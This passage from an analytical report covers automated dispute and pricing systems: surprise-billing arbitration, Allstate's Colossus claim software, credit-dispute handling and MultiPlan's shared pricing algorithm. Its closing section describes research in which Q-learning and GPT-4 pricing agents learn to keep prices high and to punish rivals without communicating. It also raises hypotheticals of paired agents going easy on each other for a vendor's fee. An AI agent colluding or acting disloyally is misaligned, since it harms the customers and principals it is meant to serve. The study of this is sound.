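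Bloomberg Law's *Health Insurers Target Consultant Over Surprise Billing Fraud* (2025) reports that insurers describe the claims as "engineered with AI". The evidence that AI was used is thin. Anthem's complaint cites HaloMD's own website when it introduces the point. Filing disputes in bulk also doesn't require HaloMD's software. In Virginia, Anthem accuses SCP Health of filing 954 disputes in one day and says 943 were ineligible. Anthem lost 329 of them.

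HaloMD (2025) replies that it is a "lifeline" for practices that lack the staff to handle the process, and that insurers have underpaid doctors for years. Its lawyers add that arbitrators decide eligibility, and that filers only have to state on the form that a case qualifies "to the best of my knowledge". The point about small practices is plausible in principle. A rural doctor with a few disputes can't learn how 15 arbitration firms behave, but a company with thousands of clients can, so HaloMD in effect sells the advantages of a repeat player. But Hoadley and Watts think many small local practices don't use the process at all, even through intermediaries, though they caution that some intermediaries file under their clients' names. The lawyers' argument is also hard to reconcile with HaloMD's advertising of an instant eligibility check, because the better that check works, the harder it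 is to explain ineligible filings as honest mistakes.

Arbitrators and insurers disagree about how many filings are ineligible. Arbitrators rejected 69 percent of disputes as ineligible in early 2022, but only 17 percent in early 2025 and 19 percent later that year. Insurers challenged 42 percent in late 2025, and in lawsuits they have put the share for particular filers at 55 percent or more. ERIC (2026), which lobbies for large employers, says that 15 percent of awards went to claims that insurers had already flagged as ineligible. Both sides have a financial interest in the answer, since insurers save money when an arbitrator throws a case out and arbitrators earn nothing from it. Even the arbitrators' figure amounts to more than 250,000 ineligible disputes in six months.

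### What the courts decided

Federal judges have dismissed insurers' lawsuits against HaloMD in California, Texas and Georgia. Judge Thomas Thrash dismissed the Georgia case in July 2026, reasoning that ruling on the insurer's claims would mean deciding again whether particular disputes were eligible, which the arbitrators had already done. HaloMD's president said the court had rejected the premise that providers' success proves the system is broken. According to Healthcare Dive, however, the judge held that the court lacked jurisdiction over the claims. He did not find that the disputes were eligible or that HaloMD had filed them honestly. Anthem's parent company, Elevance, said it would appeal. In late August, Hoadley and Watts still described the lawsuits against HaloMD as unsuccessful.

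Limits on judicial review also protect insurers. In June 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that providers can't sue an insurer that fails to pay an award and must complain to CMS instead. The House Ways and Means Committee (2025) cites a survey in which emergency physicians said that, by the 30-day deadline, insurers had not paid or had paid the wrong amount in 24 percent of settled disputes. This figure comes from the people who were owed the money, but it suggests that insurers, as well as filers, benefit when nobody enforces the rules.

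The dismissals are relevant to AI representatives because they show how an arbitration system can make its own errors impossible to correct. If a filer deceives an arbitrator about whether a dispute is eligible, the arbitrator's mistaken ruling prevents a court from examining the deception.

### Why providers win

Missed deadlines account for little of the providers' win rate. In early 2025, 22 percent of decisions were default awards, and providers won 91 percent of those. But they also won 87 percent of the cases in which both sides took part, so excluding defaults would have lowered their overall win rate by only one point. Defaults matter more to the rise in that rate between 2023 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of that rise to insurers failing to respond, which it interprets as a sign that they were disengaging from the process.

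Defaults also cost insurers a lot of money, whatever their effect on percentages. Providers won roughly 390,000 default awards in 2025, according to CMS's figures. A large volume of filings might also weaken the responses that arrive on time, since an overworked insurer may send its offer with little evidence. Some arbitration firms blame incomplete submissions for awards above the benchmark.

Providers choose which bills to dispute, and the insurance industry estimates that only 6 percent of eligible claims reach arbitration. Providers may therefore win more than half the time because they bring strong cases. But this selection does not easily explain why their win rate barely moved in 2025, when filings rose by about three-quarters. If providers had begun with their best cases, the rate should have dropped as they filed more.

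Insurers' low figures are a better explanation. Their median first payment in late 2025 was about 90 percent of the benchmark, and about 47 percent of their final offers in 2024 were at or below it. Provider groups argue that insurers set the benchmark itself too low, and a provider-funded report found that it was below insurers' actual in-network rates in more than half of cases. HaloMD's head of external affairs told Bannow that some insurers had submitted benchmarks as low as a penny.

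Final-offer arbitration gives a rough way to test this. Suppose the insurer offers exactly the benchmark and the provider asks for 445 percent of it. An arbitrator who picks the offer nearer to a fair price would side with the provider only if that price were above about 270 percent of the benchmark. An understated benchmark could therefore explain a provider's win only if it were badly understated, which it could be, particularly for cheap services. For example, the median benchmark was only $76 among 2024 neurology awards of more than 30 times the benchmark.

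If arbitrators do pick the nearer offer, providers who ask for more should also lose more often. The largest filers' results in early 2025 show only a faint version of this:

| Filer | Median award, percent of benchmark | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team Health | 277% | 94% |
| Radiology Partners | 582–594% | 92–95% |
| HaloMD | 835–920% | 82–87% |

These companies work in different specialties, so comparing them is less informative than looking at trends within each specialty. The median winning award in neurology rose from about 10 times the benchmark in 2023 to about 24 times in 2025, and in surgery from 7 to nearly 14 times. Filers seem to have learned that they could keep raising their offers and still win. Radiology awards fell in 2025, from 559 to 468 percent, but Hoadley and Watts see no sign of a limit on what a provider can ask for and win.

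Arbitrators receive a fee only for eligible disputes, and providers bring nearly all of them and have the first choice of arbitrator. A Brown University working paper that Bannow describes suggests that arbitrators may rule generously to attract more cases. Federal data identified the arbitrator in each dispute for the first time in late 2025. In the fourth quarter, one firm ruled for providers in 99.4 percent of cases, with a median award of about six times the benchmark. Another ruled for providers in 54.5 percent, with a median award of 1.6 times the benchmark. The firms that ruled for providers most often also had the most cases.

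That fits the suspicion, but it could also be because providers took their strongest cases, or their highest demands, to whichever firm they expected to be sympathetic. The cleanest test would use disputes in which the government assigned the arbitrator at random, as it sometimes does. If the gap between firms persisted there, differences between the cases could not explain it. Until someone runs this test, the most likely explanation is that insurers kept making offers that arbitrators thought were too low, and that the arbitrators' incentives made them more likely to think so. In Virginia's own arbitration system, which has tighter rules, providers won only 45 percent of cases.

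### Settlements that both sides passed up

With results this lopsided, insurers should have been keen to settle. For a service with a $300 benchmark, two sides expecting the typical results of 2025 would expect the provider to ask for $1,335, the insurer to offer $315, and the provider to win 85 percent of the time. If the loser pays a $600 arbitrator's fee and each side pays the old $115 fee, arbitration would on average be worth about $977 to the provider and cost the insurer about $1,807. Any settlement between those figures would leave both better off, even before counting their staff's time.

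In the insurers' survey, providers accepted 76 percent of first payments, negotiation resolved another 18 percent of claims, and the remaining 6 percent went to arbitration. These figures can't be confirmed from CMS's files. But among the disputes that reach arbitrators, Hoadley and Watts find little evidence that the two sides' offers have moved closer together in more than three years.

One likely reason is that insurers are thinking about later cases. CMS reports that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has paid for out-of-network care before. An insurer that settles one bill at $1,000 would therefore give providers a figure to cite in later disputes. Losing at arbitration also creates a precedent, but not one the insurer agreed to.

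Another possible reason is that the insurer may not be spending its own money. Many large employers fund their own health plans and hire an insurer to run them. Anthem says in its complaint that these employers typically reimburse it for awards. An insurer in that position represents the employer but has less reason than the employer to avoid an expensive loss.

The parties negotiate before they make their final offers, which probably doesn't help them settle. In Dorobiala and colleagues' laboratory experiments, the most cases went to arbitration when the parties followed that order.

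Better calculation by AI representatives would not remove the first two obstacles. An agent trying to get the best result in each case would settle the $300 bill for perhaps $1,200. An agent trying to minimise the insurer's costs over ten years might refuse, and the two agents would go to arbitration even though both had calculated correctly.

### When filing costs almost nothing

In the same example, suppose a provider spends $400 in staff time on each dispute, a little under half of the $857 that officials predicted for both sides combined. At the typical odds and awards, with the old $115 fee, filing is worthwhile only if the benchmark is above about $200. If software cuts the staff cost to almost nothing and the government charges $15, the threshold drops to about $35. Batching already gives large filers some of this saving. AI would extend it to everyone else, including the small practices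 that HaloMD says it exists to help.

If filing were free, the main remaining cost would be the arbitrator's fee, which the loser pays. A provider who expects to win 85 percent of the time would pay $90 per case on average, which is little deterrent. A provider with an even chance would pay $300 on average, and the benchmark would have to be at least about $170 for filing to be profitable. Free filing should therefore increase strong claims more than weak ones if arbitrators are accurate, but the fee will not separate the two if arbitrators favor the side that brings the cases.

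Insurers could automate too, but there is little public evidence on how far they have. One mid-sized health plan said it had "well over 400 people" working on disputes, which suggests little automation. Insurers tend to offer the benchmark, which would be easy to program, but a person following a simple instruction would make the same offers. Many insurers also share pricing software, such as MultiPlan's, which raises a separate problem of coordination that a later section covers.

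An insurer's AI that answered every dispute on time would nearly eliminate default awards against the insurer, so providers would no longer gain an advantage by filing in bulk on a holiday. It would do little to reduce the 84 to 87 percent share of contested cases that insurers lose unless it also made better offers. An AI that learned from past decisions how rarely benchmark offers win would probably offer more than the benchmark in many cases. That could restore the incentive to make moderate offers that final-offer arbitration is supposed to create.

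Agents that can respond without effort could also shift the workload to the arbitrators by contesting the eligibility of every dispute. So far the arbitrators have coped with rising volume. The median time to a decision fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days at the end of 2025, and in 2025 they closed more disputes than they received. Nobody outside the arbitration firms knows how much of that speed comes from software. In September 2026 Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked one of the firms whether it used AI to screen cases, compare offers or draft decisions.

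The comparison with AI representatives is also weakest in arbitration. An insurer can't opt out of a federal dispute, and an arbitrator can order it to pay nine times the benchmark. If a supplier's agent asked a retailer's agent for nine times the usual price, the retailer's agent could decline and buy elsewhere. Ten thousand such demands would be a nuisance, but the retailer could ignore them without owing anything. Sending demands in bulk is profitable when the rules make a party lose if it doesn't respond. The federal record is therefore a good guide to AI representatives working under contracts with response deadlines and compulsory arbitration, but not to the prices they would reach in a market where either side can leave.

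## Regulators' findings on settlement software run by one side

Federal agencies publish both sides' offers in disputes over surprise medical bills, but someone injured in a car accident usually doesn't learn what an employee typed into the program that helped produce the insurer's offer. State regulators began examining Allstate's use of one such program, Colossus, in March 2009.

### How Colossus priced an injury

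Allstate redesigned its claims process in 1993 and 1994, after its injury payments had risen faster than inflation and faster than the rest of the industry's. The regulators' agreement with the company, which the Idaho Department of Insurance attached to its order, describes how Colossus then valued a claim:

1. An adjuster enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis from the medical records. The program has about 600 injury profiles.
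2. Colossus applies about 10,000 rules to give the injury severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the gravest cases.
3. A curve converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, such as pain and suffering.
4. The program adds the medical bills and lost wages that the adjuster typed in, and subtracts any share of the blame that the adjuster assigned to the claimant.

An experienced employee then considered the result and set the range the adjuster would negotiate within. Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90 percent of those within the employee's range.

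The curve has a large effect on the price. Allstate updated it every 12 to 18 months in each of 119 regions by matching recent settlements to their severity points. Insurers call this tuning, and the result depends on which settlements they include.

Suppose an insurer recently settled five neck injury claims with identical severity points. It paid $8,000, $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000 for pain and suffering in four of them, and $22,000 in the fifth, after a jury verdict. It sets the top of its range at the average settlement and the bottom 20 percent lower, which Romano and Hunter say is the usual gap.

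| Settlements used for tuning | Top of range | Bottom of range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | $12,000 | $9,600 |
| All except the jury verdict | $9,500 | $7,600 |
| Later settlements, if adjusters pay the middle of the lower range | $8,550 | $6,840 |

The injury is the same in every row. Omitting one case lowers the range for every later claimant with that injury by about a fifth, and tuning the program on the resulting settlements lowers it again. If claimants refused these offers and won more in court, their verdicts would raise the range again, unless the insurer kept leaving verdicts out.

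The usual check on tuning would not detect this. Allstate divides what it paid by what Colossus recommended and aims for a ratio close to 1. Romano and Hunter explain that the recommendation in this calculation is the top of the range. In the example, the four remaining settlements total $38,000, and so do four recommendations of $9,500, so the ratio is 1. It would have been higher if the insurer had not removed the fifth case.

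An insurer can have good reasons to leave a settlement out. The jury might have awarded $22,000 because the driver was drunk, which has no bearing on how painful a neck injury is. Leaving out unusually small settlements would also raise the curve. But the insurer decides which cases are unusual, and it saves money if it excludes expensive cases more readily than small ones.

### The examination of Allstate

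Regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the examination. Their examiner collected more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million claims, and interviewed over forty current and former claims employees. The plan also allowed for a review of individual claim files, but the regulators decided this wasn't necessary.

The regulators reported that they "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", but that Allstate's managers needed to supervise the program more closely. According to Claims Journal, the company had failed to tune it consistently across regions. Steven Nachman, a senior New York regulator, told CLM, an association for the claims industry, that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning and that some had omitted important data such as jury verdicts.

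Nachman's account is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which states that the examination found no evidence of improprieties in any particular tuning. Perhaps the regulators thought the omissions were careless rather than deliberate, but careless omissions would lower later offers just as much.

Allstate paid $10 million, mainly to train regulators, and accepted several changes, including telling claimants that it might use Colossus. It admitted no wrongdoing.

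The Consumer Federation of America's *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* objects that the regulators seem to have ignored evidence that Allstate set out to cut payments with help from the consulting firm McKinsey. Romano and Hunter quote a McKinsey slide that gave the aim as "Allstate gains, others must lose." The federation also objects that the agreement keeps the examination's findings secret, and that the regulators required new tuning procedures to fix problems they said they hadn't found. It concedes that Allstate might have corrected its practices before the examination began.

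*Low Ball*'s main author, Mark Romano, had been Allstate's leading expert on Colossus and was responsible for tuning it, but the examiners never interviewed him. Yerak, in *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*, quotes him as saying that skewing began when the company installed the program and continued by various methods. Some involved the tuning data and others involved what adjusters entered. For example, even if a radiologist and a specialist both diagnosed a herniated disc, an adjuster with no medical training might record a soft-tissue injury because the scan report did not mention pressure on the spine, and the program would then apply its rules correctly but to the wrong injury.

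Romano is a well-informed witness but not a neutral one. He was criticising practices he had helped to run, and he had sued Allstate over medical leave. The two sides settled for what he calls a nominal amount, and he denies that the lawsuit influenced him.

The size of the examination doesn't resolve his objections. Comparing payments with Colossus's recommendations can't reveal underpayment if the recommendations are too low. The regulators needed an independent standard, such as earlier settlements for similar injuries, but the claims data they requested began with losses in 1995, when Allstate began introducing the program. They may have found older figures among the documents, but they published no comparison with earlier settlements. To detect wrongly coded injuries, they would have needed the claim files. If outside adjusters had recoded a few hundred randomly chosen files, regulators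 could have estimated how often Allstate's staff had downgraded a diagnosis.

The evidence on the other side is also incomplete. Romano and Hunter excerpt court records in which the vendor advertised average savings of 19.8 percent. Its director of Colossus services testified that an insurer could tune the software to aim for savings of 15 percent. This is strong evidence that an insurer could choose a saving first and adjust the valuations to match. It doesn't prove that Allstate's claimants received less than their injuries were worth, because some savings could have come from correcting overpayments.

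Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, told CLM that the examination had not found convincing evidence of systematic low offers. He was right, but the regulators had skipped the step most likely to produce such evidence. The claim that Allstate systematically underpaid people remains unproven.

### Lawyers who wrote for the software

Claimants' lawyers couldn't see the severity points, but they could guess which details would earn them. Great Demands (2009) sold demand letters "written to address the requirements of Colossus" and similar programs, for perhaps $400 on average. The letters laid out the details so an adjuster could easily enter everything likely to increase the claim.

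The law firm Brauns Law advises claimants to break their injuries down by body part. For example, they would list shoulder pain that radiates into the neck as both a shoulder injury and a neck injury. The firm recommends being equally specific with doctors, whose records might otherwise mention only the shoulder.

Demand for such advice has been steady. Trial Guides started out with a book about getting the highest possible offers from insurers that used Colossus, according to its *10 ways to improve your car crash demand letters*. In January, a BARBRI (2026) course for lawyers covered the injuries that most affect such programs' offers. The claimants' side is automating too, and BARBRI's *Leveraging Demand Letters to Obtain High Settlements in Auto Accident Cases* (2024) considers the pros and cons of having generative AI write demand letters.

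All of this is advertising, so it shows that lawyers tried to influence the program's inputs but doesn't show that they succeeded. Some of the advice is reasonable. If a claimant has two injuries and the adjuster would have entered only one, a clearer letter makes the valuation more accurate. But the same techniques could exaggerate a minor injury, just as an adjuster could understate a serious one by choosing a different code.

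Tuning could reduce other claimants' payments when a lawyer inflates a client's points. Suppose two people have the same injury, worth 1,000 points and $10,000 each, and one hires a lawyer whose letter raises the points to 1,200. If the adjuster recognizes the inflation and still pays $10,000, the insurer's records show $20,000 in payments for 2,200 points. After the next tuning, a claim accurately scored at 1,000 points would be valued at about $9,100. If AI representatives made these letters cheap, people without a representative could lose money even though nobody had treated their claims differently.

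### Credit disputes reduced to codes

Consumers who dispute a credit report have even less control over how a company records their case. Credit bureaus collect information about people's debts and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. The three largest in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. When someone reports an error, the bureau usually asks the lender or debt collector that supplied the information to check it, using a shared system called e-OSCAR.

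*Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a report from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes how little of a consumer's dispute the credit bureaus passed on to the companies that had supplied the data. The bureaus sent one or two numeric codes, added explanatory text in only 26 percent of cases, and generally did not forward the consumer's documents. They referred 85 percent of disputes about credit accounts to these companies and mostly relied on their answers. A two-page letter about a divorce and a loan could therefore reach the lender as a code meaning that the account wasn't the consumer's.

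Those figures are old, but the process has become more automated since. e-OSCAR now advertises a connection that lets lenders and credit bureaus receive and answer disputes through their own software, without logging in. CFPB (2023) found that two of the three bureaus had cut staff who handled disputes and complaints while complaints were rising. Equifax attributed its cuts to automation.

ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. If those workers had examined every item, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since hired more.

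ProPublica also describes Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice and then complained to the CFPB. All three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, but did not address her documents. She wrote again, enclosing a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her.

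One case can't show how common this is, but the CFPB alleges that superficial investigation was routine at Experian. In a January 2025 lawsuit, the agency claims that Experian often only forwarded a dispute and adopted the reply, even when it had evidence that the company replying was unreliable. According to Orrick (2025), a law firm that tracks such cases, the CFPB also alleges that Experian deleted some accounts without investigating. Careless handling can therefore remove accurate information as well as preserve errors.

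Experian says it investigates every dispute thoroughly, and no court has yet decided who is right. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in May 2025, dismissed it in August because of a problem with the filing deadline, and allowed a corrected version in October. Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026) reports that the judge rejected one of Experian's defences on January 26, 2026 but left the others in place. The CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, lists that ruling as the latest step, with the exchange of evidence ongoing.

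Private lawsuits have had mixed results. In Illinois, a woman's credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had refunded the fees that caused it. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss her claim that the three credit bureaus had failed to investigate reasonably. But NCLC (2026), a consumer-law group, warns that other courts have excused bureaus when a dispute depends on a legal question, as disputes over whether someone owes a debt often do.

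The credit bureaus' behavior also seems to depend on how closely regulators watch them. In January 2025, just before a new administration began cutting back the CFPB, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process. Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of CFPB complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had fallen by about half by October 2025, while Equifax's had not fallen similarly.

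Worse complaints alone are unlikely to explain this difference, because people can complain about all three bureaus in a single session. TransUnion attributes its decline to a new procedure that sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel. The Equifax agreement did not specifically cover CFPB complaints, so its effect is uncertain. Still, the pattern is consistent with bureaus taking more care when a regulator can penalise them.

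### Complaints from a template

The credit bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate, and there is good evidence that people file them in bulk. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and 88 percent were about credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun*, McKenna (2026) compared the text of 3.8 million published complaints. After replacing details such as dates and dollar amounts with standard markers, he found that 43 percent exactly matched at least one other complaint. The share for 2025 was 59 percent. The most common letter and its variants accounted for 93,287 complaints in 32,617 wordings, which suggests that software was rewriting it. Another 103 complaints still contained a chatbot's opening line. Sellers charge $5 to $15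 for packs that include the most common letter.

A copied letter can describe a real error, as McKenna acknowledges. Someone who is bad at writing formal letters has good reason to use a template. But some filers dispute accurate debts. They often claim identity theft, because a credit bureau must block the information within four business days of receiving an identity-theft report. Complaints citing that rule rose from 52 in 2015 to 140,101 in 2025.

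In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order temporarily halting Credit Glory, a credit-repair operation that had allegedly taken nearly $200 million from consumers. According to MyChesCo's *FTC Wins Court Freeze on Alleged $200 Million Credit Scheme*, the agency alleges that the operators disputed legitimate debts and filed false identity-theft reports, sometimes without their customers' knowledge, and that these tactics did not deliver the improvements customers had paid for.

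McKenna argues that templates work, because companies corrected something in 45.8 percent of complaints from widely used templates, compared with 20.6 percent of all others. That comparison is weaker than it looks because about 90 percent of the template complaints named one of the three large credit bureaus, compared with 40 percent of the rest. A bureau can usually satisfy a complaint by changing a report, whereas a bank might have to pay money, and McKenna's figures don't count payments. A better test would compare copied and original complaints about the same bureau in the same month.

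Mass filing and superficial investigation probably encourage each other. If a credit bureau deletes accounts without checking, sending many disputes is a sensible way to remove accurate debts. The large number of disputes then gives the bureau a reason to check even less, or to filter out anything that looks like the work of a third party. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee found these filters too broad and that they dismissed legitimate complaints. This harms people like Sheppard, who sent her own evidence about her own report.

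The companies' replies have also become repetitive. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) identifies nearly identical responses that bureaus had used more than 1,000 times each. It adds that AI agents will increase demands on companies and government. Consumers' chatbots might soon file complaints that companies' chatbots answer with form letters, without either side examining the debt.

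### Hidden valuation when each side has an agent

An injured claimant or a consumer with a credit dispute may have a good response but not know what they need to respond to. Neither can correct a code they have never seen. The claimant also can't see the curve that converts the code into a dollar amount, and Sheppard couldn't see why TransUnion doubted that she had written her own letter.

Some secrecy is normal in bargaining, and insurers have a reason to hide the computer's price range, because the Consumer Federation of America advises claimants to refuse any offer below the top of it. But the injury code is not a bargaining limit, so an insurer could tell a claimant that it had recorded whiplash instead of a herniated disc and still keep the range private. Disclosing only the range might mislead claimants. In the earlier example, a claimant who held out for the top of the range would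 get $9,500 for an injury that had brought an average of $12,000.

AI representatives could reduce this disadvantage. A claimant's agent could ask for the codes, compare them with the medical records and find a discrepancy in seconds. A company whose agents handled thousands of claims could also work out roughly how an insurer's program values each injury, because a program that follows fixed rules gives consistent results.

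An agent's discoveries would help much less with a system that can't take them into account. Sheppard's evidence was already clear, and a more persuasive letter would not have helped if the recipient acted only on a code. She also couldn't take her business elsewhere, because consumers can't stop the three credit bureaus from collecting their data. She sued all three in January 2026. A claimant's agent has more influence over an insurer if it can credibly threaten a trial, but it still can't force the insurer's agent to reveal how it reached its figure.

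The claimant's agent might also undervalue the claim. If its developer trained it on past settlements, including those that insurers reached with badly tuned software, it could learn to value the neck injury at $9,500. The two agents might then agree quickly on a figure that both treated as normal. The claimant would be unlikely to notice, just as people in Anthropic's trial did not notice that a weaker model had got them worse prices. Jury verdicts in the training data could correct the agent's estimate, unless the developer had removed them as outliers.

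## Evidence on collusion through shared or self-learning algorithms

Two agents that learned from the same skewed settlements could underpay a claimant without colluding. AI representatives could also bring about collusion in three ways.

Suppose three supermarket chains buy apples from the same orchards. If all three hire one company's AI to negotiate, that company could keep every chain's offer low, and an orchard that refused one offer would get the same offer from the other chains. If each chain uses its own agent, the agents might learn separately that raising an offer only leads the others to raise theirs, and stop trying to outbid each other. Within a single negotiation, an orchard's agent and a supermarket's agent could also avoid bargaining hard with each other, or rush into a deal because the company that supplies both agents earns a fee on every sale. The orchard and the supermarket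 would bear the cost.

Most of the evidence on shared negotiators comes from lawsuits, and most on separate agents comes from laboratory experiments. There is very little evidence on disloyal pairs.

### One pricing service for most insurers

MultiPlan, whose parent company renamed itself Claritev in 2025, helps health insurers decide what to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. *Memorandum Opinion and Order on motions to dismiss* (Kennelly, 2025), a ruling by the federal judge overseeing the main group of lawsuits against MultiPlan, describes the service. MultiPlan's Data iSight program takes a provider's bill and calculates a rate from the provider's costs and the median payment for similar services. The insurer can add its own limits, such as a cap of 250 percent of the rate under Medicare, the government's insurance program for older people. MultiPlan will also negotiate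 with providers for the insurer, and a provider who accepts the payment must agree not to bill the patient for the rest.

MultiPlan's fee is a percentage of the savings, according to the Arizona Attorney General's 2026 *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. If a surgeon bills $1,000 and the fee is 5 percent, MultiPlan earns $35 when the surgeon accepts $300 but only $25 when the surgeon gets $500. MultiPlan therefore gains from low payments, but the fee is not evidence of a conspiracy, because an adviser who worked for only one insurer on the same terms would also gain from them.

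The providers suing MultiPlan allege a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common intermediary rather than directly. More than 700 insurers and other payers had contracts with MultiPlan, including the 15 largest, and in 2019 it processed over 80 percent of out-of-network payments. Each contract could be legal on its own, so the providers have to show that the insurers were, in effect, also agreeing with each other.

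It isn't enough that the insurers all switched to MultiPlan. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree not to compete, but it doesn't oblige them to compete. Courts therefore look for "plus factors", which are circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Kennelly found two of the providers' arguments plausible:

- An insurer that paid much less than its rivals would risk doctors turning its patients away, and then customers leaving. Cutting payments was safer if the other insurers did the same.
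- MultiPlan allegedly acted as a go-between. The providers say it told UnitedHealth enough for the insurer to work out how its competitors calculated their rates, and offered in an email to bring it "back into alignment with its primary competitor group".

He was not persuaded that Data iSight itself pools insurers' confidential data, because MultiPlan's papers mention only public data. He also rejected the argument that the existence of cheaper pricing tools proved insurers were conspiring.

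Cigna's early use of MultiPlan is a weak point in the first of the two accepted arguments. The insurer began using it in April 2015, about a year before several of its largest rivals, and the insurers say there is little evidence that Cigna lost customers. Kennelly answers that doctors would have needed time to notice the low payments and turn patients away, and that the other insurers had joined by then. That is possible, but evidence from Cigna's first year could test it.

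MultiPlan argues that its rates are only recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Judge denies MultiPlan, payers' motions to toss price-fixing litigation* reports two further arguments, that the service uses public data and that providers can refuse the rate and seek payment from the patient or insurer. Kennelly replied that insurers may be free to depart from a rate, but that doesn't mean they do, and that providers allegedly accept more than 95 percent of first offers. He also cited a contract that obliged the insurer Aetna "not to reduce" rates that MultiPlan had negotiated. On its face, that clause stops Aetna only from paying less, so it seems to be weak evidence of a plot to keep payments low.

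On June 3, 2025, Kennelly refused to dismiss the antitrust claims. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he decided only that the case could go on.

The US Department of Justice had already rejected part of MultiPlan's defence as a matter of law. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) argues that competitors can break antitrust law by jointly using an algorithm to set starting prices, even if they sometimes depart from those prices. It adds that a sales pitch can be an invitation to collude if the seller tells a customer that its rivals heard the same pitch and hints that the product will help them avoid competing. The department took no position on whether MultiPlan or the insurers had done any of this. According to Arizona's complaint, MultiPlan told UnitedHealth that seven of its top ten competitors already used the tool, which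 might qualify as such an invitation, although sellers of almost any popular business software boast about which rivals use it.

Courts reached different results in 2026. The *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a filing in a related case, reports that on February 6 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of antitrust claims that a group of Long Island anesthesiologists brought against UnitedHealthcare. In late March, a Massachusetts judge let a similar case proceed against Zelis, a smaller pricing company. HFMA's *Out-of-network pricing lawsuits test MultiPlan, Zelis business models* (2026) says the judge found it plausible that Zelis's prices were "take-it-or-leave-it" for providers. Zelis says the lawsuit has no merit.

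HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers* reports that Kennelly then ruled for the providers twice more. He rejected the defence that providers' own improper billing should limit what they can recover, and on June 26 he allowed some providers to add 17 insurers as defendants. No trial has yet tested whether the insurers agreed to anything, and the first trials are likely in early 2028. A new complaint in July alleges that the scheme also affected payments by insurers that never used MultiPlan (Romero, 2026, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*).

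The dispute over confidential data could be decisive. Arizona alleges that insurers feed private claims data into MultiPlan's algorithm and can all access the resulting database, which MultiPlan denies. *MultiPlan Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Survive Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that earlier rulings on shared pricing software depended largely on whether the software used rivals' private data. Judges let cases proceed against companies whose software allegedly used such data from landlords or meat producers, but dismissed two cases about casino hotels because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the software used it.

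### The Ingenix precedent

Health insurers had relied on a shared source of prices before. In 1998 UnitedHealth bought the two independent databases that insurers used to estimate what doctors normally charged, and combined them in a subsidiary called Ingenix. For about a decade, most insurers calculated out-of-network payments from Ingenix's figures, which were lower than providers expected.

According to Arizona's complaint, the New York Attorney General and others asserted that Ingenix had mixed in irrelevant discounted prices and "scrubbed" the highest valid charges. Critics of Colossus similarly accused Allstate of leaving out expensive settlements. In both cases, the people who chose the data could lower the result without changing the formula. In a 2009 settlement with New York, UnitedHealth agreed to close Ingenix, pay $50 million towards an independent replacement, FAIR Health, and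 use FAIR Health for at least five years. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the accusations.

Insurers began moving to MultiPlan as these obligations expired. Cigna's ended in early 2015, shortly before it signed its contract with MultiPlan. The timing looks suspicious, but an insurer free to choose its method again would also have had an ordinary reason to pick a cheaper one.

When Ingenix's figures were too low, providers billed patients for the difference, and those bills led to the New York investigation. A provider who accepts MultiPlan's offer can't bill the patient for the difference and has to absorb it, so patients may never learn that their insurer paid less. The effects of a shared AI negotiator could be just as hard to notice if each of its deals required the other side to keep the terms private.

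A company that supplied one negotiating agent to all three supermarket chains would face similar questions. Its legal position would be weak if it used each chain's private offers to advise the others, or promised to keep them in line, and much safer if it trained the agent only on public prices and left each chain to set its own limits. But the orchards might fare no better. If the public data led the agent to open every negotiation at $8 a box, all three chains would open at $8 without having agreed to anything.

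### Separate agents that stop competing

Agents can keep prices high without a common supplier. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning programs, which try out prices and keep a running estimate of the long-run profit from each. Programs that competed repeatedly learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it by lowering theirs for a while, then gradually returned to high prices.

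Such programs need long and costly training, so some economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models don't have this drawback. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each was told to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or say that the rival was a machine, and the agents could not talk to each other.

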